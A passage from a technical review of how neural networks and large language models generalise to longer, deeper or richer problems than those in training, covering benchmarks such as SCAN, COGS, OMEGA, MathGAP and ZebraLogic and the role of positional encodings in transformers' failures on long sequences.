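Later work improved on these scores. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised the transformer's score on the longer PCFG SET inputs from 50% to 85%, largely by changing the training settings and the positional encoding. A year later Denny Zhou and colleagues reached at least 99% on SCAN's length split with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave it 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones before answering. This was a loose test, because SCAN had been public on GitHub for years and the model may have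 been trained on it.

### What else changes when SCAN's commands get longer

No SCAN command has more than nine words, so the length split mainly tests longer outputs. "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping four times, which makes eight actions. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" therefore takes 24 actions.

The training limit was 22 actions, so no training command could apply both "around" and "thrice" to walk, look, run or jump. Training included "jump around left twice" and "jump opposite left thrice", but the network had to combine "around" and "thrice" for these verbs without an example. Based on a count of the commands that SCAN's grammar allows, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands (80%) contain this missing combination.

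Lake and Baroni found it striking that accuracy dropped sharply between commands with 25 actions and commands with 26. The combination of phrases missing from training occurs in 2% of the test commands with 24 actions, 43% of those with 25 and all of those with 26. It may well account for much of the drop, which would then have little to do with the one extra action. Lake and Baroni pointed out that the test joins phrases that were never joined in training, and they considered this fair for a system that translates the commands correctly. It is a fair test of whether a network has learned the meanings of the words, but a network that fails it hasn't necessarily failed because of length.

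They also told the network how long its output should be, so that it could not stop too early. This raised the best network's accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell from about 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48. All the 48-action commands contain the missing combination twice, so the effects of length and novelty again can't be separated.

Daniel Keysers and colleagues tested novelty more directly in 2020 with CFQ, a set of questions paired with database queries. As Kim and Linzen explain, its hard splits keep the basic words and relations about equally common in training and test data but make their combinations as different as possible. The networks scored above 97% on a random split and below 20% on average on the hard ones. Keysers and colleagues did not split the questions by length, so new combinations seem able to lower accuracy about as much as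 SCAN's length split did.

A high score on SCAN can also be misleading. Vegner and colleagues cite Joost Bastings and others, who argued that simple modelling tricks can solve SCAN without any structured representation of the commands.

### Separating length from difficulty

Longer problems can be harder even for a model trained on many of them. In the PCFG SET experiments, researchers controlled for this by comparing networks trained only on inputs of up to eight operations against networks whose training included longer ones. Both groups had roughly the same number of training examples and were compared on test inputs of the same size, so any remaining difference should come from the missing long examples.

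The transformer did worse at every number of operations when its training lacked long examples. The results for the other two networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network, are less clear. Their overall accuracy fell from 79% to 30% and from 85% to 31%, respectively, but for a given number of operations they did about as well as versions trained on long examples. *Compositionality decomposed* concludes that all three networks struggle to extend what they have learned, and it reports lower scores at almost every length and depth. However, much of the fall for the LSTM and convolutional network probably happened because the length test contained only hard problems.

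"Longer" also has a specific meaning in the PCFG SET split, where the test inputs require more operations than the training inputs. The test inputs averaged 33 tokens, well within the training range of up to 53. In this report's terms, the split mainly tests solution length.

Another possible confound is that longer inputs are more likely to contain a difficult operation. The networks performed worse on "repeat", which doubles the length of the output, than on operations that delete one of two strings. Average performance on long inputs therefore depends on which operations they contain as well as on their length.

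### Deeper sentences and the format of the answer

COGS tests nesting depth with sentences such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" and chains of prepositional phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor". The training sentences had at most two levels of nesting, and the test sentences had three to twelve. Kim and Linzen considered whether this was too difficult, and cited evidence that people can understand three to five levels of this kind of nesting. On those levels alone, the best network scored 3% and the transformer 0%.

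The networks sometimes succeeded at a new depth, but never when the correct output was longer than any they had trained on. The few successes all had exactly three levels, the smallest new depth, and their correct outputs had at most 120 tokens, compared with 153 for the longest training output.

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced much of this failure to the way COGS writes its answers. The formula for "A cat smiled" is:

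```
cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)
```

The numbers record the positions of the words, counting from zero, so "cat" gets 1 and "smiled" gets 2. A longer sentence needs higher numbers. If 47 is the highest number in the training formulas, the network has learned nothing about the symbol for 48 and cannot be expected to use it correctly. But the numbers are only names, so replacing every 48 with an unused lower number would leave the meaning of the formula unchanged, though it would be scored as wrong on COGS.

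To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues made longer training examples by joining existing ones end to end and renumbering the formulas. The new examples had longer sequences and higher numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of them added to the training data, small LSTMs and transformers far exceeded the best published scores on deeper nesting, which were 25% for clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases. So the networks could handle new depths much better than the original scores suggested, provided they had been trained on long sequences.

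It is less clear whether the numbers themselves were the main obstacle. Kim and Linzen had found that only 0.5% of the errors on deeper sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its output too early. Joining examples gives a network practice with high numbers and long outputs at the same time, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

Other format changes also had large effects. Wu and colleagues built a revised dataset, also called ReCOGS, which replaces word positions with random numbers and accepts any consistent renaming. Networks did worse on it than on a version that kept the positions, presumably because the positions had helped them identify which word each symbol referred to. The original format therefore made one part of the task harder and another part easier.

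Earlier researchers removed the variables altogether and obtained much higher scores, but the simplified formulas lose some of the meaning. For example, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes something like "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could be about two zebras.

A model can also score well on COGS overall while failing on longer sentences. 18 of the benchmark's 21 test categories put a familiar word into a familiar structure, which *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes as little more than clever template filling. Csordás and colleagues raised the overall score from 35% to 81%, but their score on both kinds of deeper nesting was 0%, according to Wu and colleagues. Kim and Linzen saw no improvement when they made their transformer five times larger.

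Later models have done much better on the nesting itself. For some time, only methods that represented sentences as trees, which build in the nested structure, achieved high accuracy. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) reports high accuracy on both kinds of nesting with a model that doesn't use trees. The model first predicts which symbols belong in the output, then puts them in order.

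### SLOG, and depths that training skipped

SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, focuses on new structures. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), it has 17 test categories with 1,000 sentences each, and six of them test depth across three kinds of nesting, including centre embedding. For each kind, one category goes deeper than anything in training. The other uses a depth of three, which is missing from training although a depth of four is present, so extra length can't explain a failure there.

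*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) used SLOG to test whether a model could improve on deeply nested sentences without training on any. The researchers gave T5, a transformer from Google, extra training in rearranging the syntax of ordinary sentences. Two versions of this training raised accuracy on centre embedding of depth five or more by 8 and 14 percentage points. The researchers found no sign of even two levels of centre embedding in the sentences used for the extra training.

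It is debatable whether depth is a separate ability. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) groups some of SLOG's depth tests with tests of position. On this view, putting a modified noun phrase inside a third level of nesting is much like using one as a subject when the training data had such phrases only as objects, because both put a familiar kind of phrase in a new place. This fits the conjecture by Vegner and colleagues that any sentence of unseen length must put some word in a new position.

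Networks can also fail on sequences shorter than those they were trained on. In 2021 Dušan Variš and Ondřej Bojar trained transformers to edit strings and to translate between languages, restricting the lengths of the training examples. Performance dropped when the test sequences were either longer or shorter than those in training, and the models tended to produce outputs of similar length to those in the training examples.

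### Tests with artificial languages

In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used formal languages, whose strings follow exact rules, to compare several kinds of network. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Recognising a regular language requires only a fixed amount of memory, while recognising correctly nested brackets of several types requires a stack, where the last item stored is the first to come out.

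Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed to generalise on tasks beyond the regular languages. LSTMs also generalised on tasks that required only counting. Only networks with an added stack or memory tape generalised on the more demanding tasks. These networks were small and answered without a chain of thought, so the results don't directly apply to a large model that can write out intermediate steps.

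Results also depend on how much longer the test sequences are. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* describes two studies of counting with bracket strings that used training sets of the same size and length. The first tested LSTMs on somewhat longer strings, with encouraging results. The second, by Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues in 2022, added much longer strings, and its networks did not generalise well to them. Testing only up to twice the training length can miss a failure that appears at ten times that length.

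For the word-order study, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe created 96 artificial languages out of mostly English words, each with a different set of word-order rules. They trained the networks on sentences of 3 to 8 words, then tested them on new sentences of the same lengths, of 9 or 10 words, and of 11 to 20 words. The main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The table gives the range of averages across the six basic orders of subject, object and verb.

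| Network | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 38–39 | 86–98 | 132–208 |
| Simple recurrent network | 40–41 | 67–70 | 92–118 |

The LSTM was slightly better on short sentences and clearly worse on long ones, so performance at familiar lengths was a poor predictor of which network would generalise. Word order barely affected the LSTM's performance on short sentences. On the longest ones, its perplexity was 132 with subject–object–verb, the most common order in the world's languages, and 208 with verb–object–subject, a rare one. Across the 96 languages, both recurrent networks tended to generalise better with common word orders. For transformers, this tendency was significant only on the short sentences.

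Perplexity makes the networks look worse on longer sentences than some other measures do, because a network can be much less certain about the next word and still apply many of the rules correctly. The researchers also took sentences of 9 or 10 words and tested whether each network assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence than to a version with one wrong word. All three kinds of network did so about 97% of the time when the error was in a marker for subject or object, and between 77% and 85% of the time when it was in the type of verb.

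The study has no equivalent of the PCFG SET control, since none of its networks trained on long sentences. Some of the rise in perplexity may therefore be unrelated to the training limit. However, the researchers made most of the longer sentences by joining or inserting shorter patterns, often with a conjunction, which limits how much new structure they contain. They also built two separate test sets with relative clauses in more complicated positions. Those constructions don't fit into eight words, so they were absent from training, and in these sets length and novelty again increase together.

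### More steps for large language models

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) is a loose test of large language models that uses short stories about the positions of objects. A story might place A above B and B to the left of C, and the question might ask for the direction from A to C. A program creates each story by walking at random across a grid, without visiting any point twice, and writing one sentence per step. The number of steps, or hops, is therefore the number of sentences the model has to combine.

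The prompt contained five solved examples with one to ten hops, and the test questions had up to 100. By default, the sentences were in random order. The table gives accuracy for three models. With eight possible answers, random guessing would be 12.5% accurate.

| Hops | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 29% | 62% | 65% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% | 52% |
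| 20 | 15% | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| 100 | 15% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, lost most of its accuracy within three hops. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models, declined more slowly and were the strongest in the comparison. Their accuracy was well above chance at 10 hops, but dropped considerably at 50 and was close to chance at 100. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The effects of changing the task are more likely to hold for newer models.

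Sentence order had a very large effect. In a separate comparison, McPheat and colleagues gave o4-mini a prompt whose examples had their sentences in order. The model then solved 69% of the 50-hop stories that were also in order, but only 16% of shuffled stories with the same number of sentences, objects and hops. It could therefore often follow 50 steps, but had much more trouble when it also had to search the story for the next sentence at each step. At 100 hops, it solved only 39% of the ordered stories.

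Adding irrelevant sentences to ordered stories also reduced o4-mini's accuracy at 50 hops, from 69% to 39%. DecompSR can vary sentence order, irrelevant sentences and the kinds of names separately, but it cannot vary the number of hops alone. Each extra hop adds a sentence and an object, which increases both the input length and one aspect of richness.

Some scores also depend on how the researchers ran and marked the test. OpenAI's o1 scored only 4% at ten hops, far below chance, because it often replied that the story didn't contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues reasonably counted this as wrong, since every story has an answer. But it is a different failure from giving a wrong direction, and o1 did it less often when the prompt had no solved examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20% at ten hops, but the researchers limited its output to 512 tokens, which may have been too few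 for long stories.

In another experiment, the models only had to translate each story into logical facts, and a conventional program did the reasoning. Given a perfect translation, the program was right every time. Each sentence could be translated on its own, so a longer story gave the model more to translate but didn't require deeper reasoning, yet accuracy still fell. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the translator, accuracy was about 90% at 10 hops, 70% at 50 and 50% at 100. A constant 0.7% chance per hop of a mistake that ruins the answer would produce almost exactly these figures. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from about 60% at 50 hops to 20% at 100, whereas a constant error rate would have left it at about 36%.

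## How well do models handle problems richer than those they were trained on?

A question can become much richer while staying almost the same length. In an example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the task is to count the rectangles inside a regular octagon, where each side of a rectangle must lie on a side or diagonal of the octagon. The test version replaces the octagon with a regular dodecagon, which has twelve sides. Only the name of the polygon changes in the question, but the total number of sides and diagonals rises from 28 to 66. The solution also gets longer because there are more rectangles to count.

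OMEGA pairs training and test problems in mathematics to examine three abilities, including exploration and composition. Exploratory tests use larger versions of the training problems, such as problems about dodecagons after training on octagons. Compositional tests need two skills that the model was trained on separately. For example, a model trained to find roots of polynomials and common divisors of whole numbers might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

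Transformative tests resemble the training problems but make the familiar method impractical. In training, a model might have to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which it can do by working through cases. In the test, it has to count the *n*-letter words when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through cases is impractical for a general *n*, but the model can start from the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited copies. The limit rules out only the three words that repeat one letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

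Counting the rectangles in a dodecagon can be an exploratory or a compositional problem, depending on what the model was trained on. Sun and colleagues introduce it as an exploratory example, but in their experiments they use it as a compositional test after training on rotated polygons and letter patterns. None of the 41 problem families they list involves counting rectangles, so their results don't show how a model trained only on the octagon version would handle dodecagons.

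The exploratory tests they did run measure several things. Each family of tests has numbered levels, and what increases from one level to the next depends on the family.

| Family | Training (levels 1–2) | Test (level 3) | Longer input? | Longer solution? | Richer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | 4–12 digits | 15–20 digits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding a number with given digit properties | 2–3 digits | 4 digits | No | Yes, by trial and error | No |
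| Rotated polygons | 2–3 diagonals | 4 diagonals | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Graphs of composed functions | 2–3 functions | 4 functions | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Up to 3 houses or attributes | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What training on simpler problems improves

For each test, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. They controlled this extra training but not Alibaba's original training.

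The exploratory gains were often large. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the sizes used in training and reached 83% at the next size up. The puzzles were multiple choice, so some of the original 30% probably came from guessing. Geometry accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the training levels but only 8 at the next level. On problems about distributing letters among boxes, the model still scored 0% at the larger sizes. A related model specialised in mathematics gained 51 points on average at the training levels and 24 beyond them.

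The model sometimes generalised better to richer problems than to problems that were only longer. The logic puzzles grow in all three respects, yet the model generalised well to harder ones. Finding a greatest common divisor involves two numbers and one procedure at every level, so only the length grows, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether the model trained on levels 1–2 or levels 1–4. With training on levels 1–4, the test was just one level above the training, as it was for the puzzles.

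Training on separate skills improved those skills much more than it improved combinations of them. Accuracy on rotated polygons, for example, rose from 13% to 69%, but most combined tasks improved by less than 6 points. The group containing the dodecagon question was an exception, rising from 5% to 20%. Each group had between 20 and 50 problems, so this gain represents only three to eight more correct answers. It shrank to 5 points or less when the researchers replaced either of the two trained skills with a related one.

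The trained skills may not have been enough for the combined tasks. Practice in rotating polygons and finding words where one *p* follows another does not obviously teach a model which diagonals of a dodecagon form rectangles. A model could fail because it lacks some further skill, even if it can combine the two it has.

Other experiments found better results with combinations. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same three kinds of test to programming. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, a model wrote fully correct programs for 60–70% of problems that combined them, such as a simulation with both a moving box and gravity. It had solved almost none before this training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate correct outputs. Reinforcement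 learning did better on new combinations across several benchmarks, while the models trained to imitate overfitted to combinations common in training. OMEGA's small gains on combinations therefore seem to depend on its tasks and training, and are weak evidence of a general limit.

Transformative tests remained difficult in both mathematics and programming. In OMEGA, accuracy after training was often 0%, and the one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. In one case, training did harm. The task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. Practice in calculating rank row by row improved accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points, but accuracy on matrices whose rank can be found from a pattern fell from 70% to 40%. For instance, a chequerboard of ones and zeros has only two different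 rows, so its rank is 2 however large it is. Such a matrix is not rich, so transformative tests measure something other than richness.

More recent scores on OMEGA are hard to compare with these. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model that had 64 attempts at each problem in a mixture of harder problems. The model solved 45.4% of the problems at least once when its worked training solutions used varied strategies, and 39.4% when the solutions were similar. However, the model's later reinforcement learning included other problems from the harder sets, so this no longer tested whether it could go beyond its training.

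### When only the worked examples are simpler

Even without retraining a model, a researcher can control the worked examples in its prompt. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) does this with arithmetic word problems that a program generates from proof trees. The root of each tree is the answer, the leaves are the facts stated in the problem, and each node in between is a conclusion that follows from the nodes branching directly from it.

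The program starts with the form of the answer, such as "Sam has some number of apples". It picks a rule that could prove this, then rules that could prove that rule's premises, and continues until the proof tree is the required size. It then turns the facts into sentences, the starting statement into a question and the proof into a worked solution.

In one example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has more apples than Sam by that same difference, so Sam has 19. The tree has a depth of 2, because the longest route from a fact to the answer takes two steps, and a width of 5, because there are five facts. It is nonlinear because the last step combines two earlier conclusions, Lucy's total and the difference of 8. In a linear problem, each step uses at most one earlier conclusion.

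Opedal and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 400 problems of each size under four conditions. In these conditions, the prompt contained no worked examples, only one-step examples, a range of examples all simpler than the test problem, or examples as complex as the test problem. The table shows the ranges. The sentence counts follow from the researchers' rules for building the trees.

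| Type of problem | Simpler examples | Test problems | Sentences of fact in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, increasing depth | Depth 1–5 | Depth 6–10 | 7–11 |
| Linear, increasing width | Width 2–6 | Width 7–11 | 7–11 |
| Nonlinear, increasing depth | Depth 1–2 | Depth 3–6 | 10–85 |

All three series increase the input length, the solution length and the number of people in the problem. In the nonlinear series, the number of sentences roughly doubles with each extra level, so a modest increase in depth makes the problem far longer.

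Accuracy generally fell as the problems grew, probably because larger problems were harder for the models. Having only simpler examples in the prompt did not seem to be the main reason. A range of simple examples often worked about as well as examples that matched the test problem, and usually better than one-step examples alone. Matching examples sometimes gave no improvement over having no examples. If the models had failed mainly because they couldn't generalise from simpler examples, matching examples should have helped more consistently.

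The open models also did worse on wide problems than on deep ones with the same number of sentences. In a wide problem, the model is given the number of pieces of fruit each of seven people has and must find the total. MathGAP counts this as a single proof step, although adding seven numbers takes six additions, as many as a chain of depth six. The models may do better on deep problems because working through a chain tends to lead the model to write down each intermediate result, whereas in a one-step proof it adds all the numbers at once.

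Nonlinear problems were harder still. One of depth 3 has ten facts, the same as a linear chain of depth 9, but accuracy was considerably lower in most cases. The two differ in structure, because the solver of a nonlinear problem has to keep one conclusion while working out another. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, since nonlinear problems also use a rule about equal differences that linear problems don't need. Opedal and colleagues found errors of both kinds in the models' answers.

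Some of the apparent limit on how complex a problem models can solve came from a cap on output length. On nonlinear problems of depth 7, which have 170 facts, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 0.25% when it could write at most 4,096 tokens and 76.5% when it could write 10,000. The lower cap therefore caused most of the failures at 4,096 tokens.

Shuffling the sentences made similar problems almost impossible again. With up to 25,000 tokens, o1 solved 5% of 100 shuffled problems of depth 7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11%. McPheat and colleagues found the same weakness with their position stories. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early reasoning models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

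MathGAP controls only what appears in the prompt. Opedal and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that the models were never trained on similar problems, though they consider such training unlikely, especially on the most complex problems.

### Larger search spaces

In a logic-grid puzzle, clues such as "the person who loves cooking is directly left of the person who likes milk" determine who lives in each house and what they like. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles, each with two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Their program starts from a full solution, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as the remaining ones still allow only that solution.

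With N houses, there are N! ways to assign the values of one attribute, so M attributes give a search space of

$$(N!)^M.$$

A puzzle with two houses and six attributes has 64 possible arrangements, while one with six houses and two attributes has 518,400, although both grids have twelve cells to fill. A puzzle with six of each has about 10¹⁷. A larger search space does not always make a puzzle harder, because good clues can eliminate most of the arrangements immediately. The researchers therefore also ran a conventional solver, Z3, and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack.

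Larger ZebraLogic puzzles usually have more entities and more clues, and take more steps to solve, but the search space grows far faster than the text. The table shows the original results, where a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right.

| Model | Under 10³ possibilities | 10³–10⁶ | 10⁶–10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
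| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Lin and colleagues called this decline a "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent constraints on the reasoning of then-current models. Later models mostly avoid this decline at these sizes. The score-tracking site LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B A22B Thinking at 97.3% overall on *ZebraLogic*. Even if all of its errors were among the 200 puzzles in the largest size group, it would have solved at least 86% of that group, compared with 42.5% for the best of the original models.

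This is a loose test, though, and ZebraLogic has been public since early 2025, so the newer models may have trained on puzzles just as rich. Sun and colleagues raised a modest model's accuracy from 30% to 91% with only 1,000 small puzzles, so a company could easily train a model on enough puzzles of the sizes tested. Some newer systems also still do worse as the puzzles get larger. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports that a specially trained model failed on 22% of the puzzles in the second-largest group and 80% in the largest.

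Handing the search to a conventional program avoids much of the difficulty. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), a 24-billion-parameter language model translated the clues and a solver searched for the solution. This method scored 97.9% on ZebraLogic, and its best result on a new set with larger puzzles was about 85%.

### More operations, and more statements to ignore

ZebraLogic can't add irrelevant material independently of the puzzle's size. *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies the two separately, using school-style arithmetic problems about subjects such as animals in zoos. Each problem starts as a graph linking quantities by the calculations that produce them. A problem's operation count is the number of operations on the shortest route to the answer. The program then adds irrelevant quantities that depend on the relevant ones but don't affect the answer.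 They resemble the rest of the problem, so a search tool can't easily filter them out.

In GSM-Infinite, adding operations to a problem lengthens the solution, but it also requires more entities and more text. Adding irrelevant statements increases the input length and the number of entities without changing the necessary solution. The benchmark can therefore vary input length and the number of entities while holding solution length fixed, but it cannot lengthen the solution alone.

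As the number of operations rose, accuracy typically stayed high at first, then dropped steeply and levelled off near zero. On the hardest set without irrelevant statements, GPT-4o's accuracy first fell below 50% at 18 operations and DeepSeek-R1's at 100. Most problems in GSM8K, the human-written set that inspired the benchmark, need only three or four operations.

Zhou and colleagues scored each model by adding up its accuracy over increasing numbers of operations until accuracy dropped below 5%. The next table compares three models on problems with and without irrelevant statements.

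| Model | Score, no irrelevant statements | Score at 8,000 tokens | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 564 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the best score of the three models without irrelevant statements and the worst at 32,000 tokens. This suggests that doing many operations and picking out the relevant ones are partly different abilities. The irrelevant statements add new quantities as well as new words, so these scores can't show whether the quantities or the words caused the decline.

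These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers could only assume that their training contained nothing similar. That assumption is weaker for newer models, since others now use the generator to make training data. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), for example, used it to make training and test problems from the same distribution.

### Do richer problems cause a different kind of failure?

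Models often seem to fail on richer problems in much the same way as on longer ones. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a task that mostly becomes longer as the matrix grows. Calculations made up about 65% of the reasoning at the lowest difficulty level but less than 40% at the highest, where guesses about the answer replaced them. The remaining calculations were more often correct on the larger matrices, so the model was leaving out more of the work, not simply making more mistakes.

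Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the logic puzzles, which become richer as well as longer. On puzzles where the solver met up to about 20 contradictions, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per contradiction. Beyond 30 contradictions, its reasoning stopped getting longer even though the puzzles required more.

Changing the kind of step a problem requires can also affect accuracy in much the same way as adding steps. Zhou and colleagues tested models on both "forward" and "reverse" problems. A forward problem might give the number of each animal in a zoo and ask for the total, while a reverse problem might give the total and ask for the number of lions. Of 18 models, 17 did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones in the medium set, and 13 did worse in the hard set. Mistral Large's accuracy curve had almost the same shape for both kinds, but it began to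 fall at fewer operations on reverse problems, as if they were forward problems with more steps.

Accuracy usually declines gradually as problems get longer, but problems that need a new method seem to be different. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examined 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model could already solve 42 of them before reinforcement learning, and no trained version solved 34 of the others, most of which came from a few families. That left about 24 where training could make a difference. The model mostly either had a method that worked or never found one.

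## Why do transformers trained on short sequences fail on long ones?

A transformer's basic design lets the same weights process a sequence of any length, as Zhao, Feng and colleagues point out in *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023). Failures on long sequences must therefore come from what the weights learned on short ones, or from how attention changes when there are more tokens.

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies matching entries and adds up the products to give each of those tokens a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average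 of the values. Shuffling the earlier tokens wouldn't change this average, so designers normally add information about token positions, called a positional encoding.

### Positions that never occurred in training

The simplest positional encoding, which GPT-3 used, is a table with one learned vector for each position. The network adds each vector to the token at that position. If the table ends at the training length, the model has no way to represent later positions. A longer table doesn't help, because the extra vectors don't affect any predictions during training, so the model doesn't learn useful values for them.

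In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) isolated this failure in a network with one layer and one attention head. In the simplest version of their task, the network had to copy the second-to-last token of a sequence. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, with 20 possible tokens, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. With learned absolute positions, accuracy was 100% at the training lengths and about 7% beyond them. On longer sequences, the head kept attending to a fixed place among the first 16 positions, wherever the target was. Stretching or rescaling the table of position embeddings after training left accuracy at chance.

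Position numbers can hurt a model's performance even on short sequences. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave models ordinary sentences but numbered the words from, say, 101 instead of 1. Sentence length and the distances between words stayed the same, and all the numbers were within the models' usual range. Three of the four model families, including GPT-2, became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The test is slightly unfair, because in training a word at position 101 always had 100 tokens before it. Still, a model that used only relative positions would not have been affected.

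Most modern open-weight models use rotary encoding instead, according to *Jet-Long* (2026). This method takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ per token, the query's arrow at position m turns by mθ and the key's arrow at position n turns by nθ, so the angle between them changes by (m − n)θ. The score adds up the contributions of all the pairs:

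$$a(m-n) = \sum_j r_j \cos\bigl((m-n)\theta_j + \varphi_j\bigr),$$

where rⱼ is the product of the two arrows' lengths and φⱼ is the angle between them before turning. Only the distance m − n matters, so two tokens at positions 5 and 8 get the same score as they would at positions 1,005 and 1,008. When Singh and colleagues used rotary encoding in their small network, it attended most strongly to the right token at every length they tested. Accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens, three times the longest training sequence.

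Larger models with rotary encoding do much worse. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA 7B, a Meta model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity was 7.2 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, about as bad as an untrained model's. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that rotary models behaved more like those with absolute positions than like those with other relative schemes.

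Rotary encoding gives the same score at the same distance, but transformers that use it fail on longer sequences because these also contain new distances. The encoding rotates pairs of dimensions at very different speeds. In LLaMA 2, which has 64 pairs in each head and was trained on 4,096 tokens, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000, so it turns only about 27 degrees over the whole training length. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* that 46 pairs complete at least one turn during training and 18 do not. Beyond 4,096 tokens, those 18 reach angles that did not occur in training.

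A model trained on short sequences can fail on long ones even when the text it needs is nearby. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained on 2,048 tokens cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900. A likely explanation is that softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among all the tokens, so a distant token that gets a huge score by accident reduces the weight on the nearby evidence. To show that this could happen, Chen and colleagues fitted the rotary formula to random scores at distances of up to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed between about −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. A trained model's scores need not be so extreme. However, when Liu and colleagues measured scores in versions of LLaMA 2 with modified rotation speeds, the contribution of the 18 slower-rotating pairs of dimensions varied greatly at long distances,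 while that of the 46 faster pairs stayed fairly stable.

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models use the slowly rotating pairs mainly to match meanings, so these pairs may not encode position at all. When the networks in its experiments could learn their own rotation speeds, training slowed these pairs almost to a standstill. If this is right, their rotation does little harm within the training length, where they hardly turn, but spoils the matches in longer sequences.

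The best evidence that positions caused LLaMA's collapse comes from an experiment that changed only the position numbers. Chen and colleagues divided each number by four, so that 8,192 tokens fitted into the trained range. Before any further training, this reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20. The model was still reading four times as many tokens as in training, so the extra tokens can explain only a small part of the collapse.

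### Attention that spreads too thin

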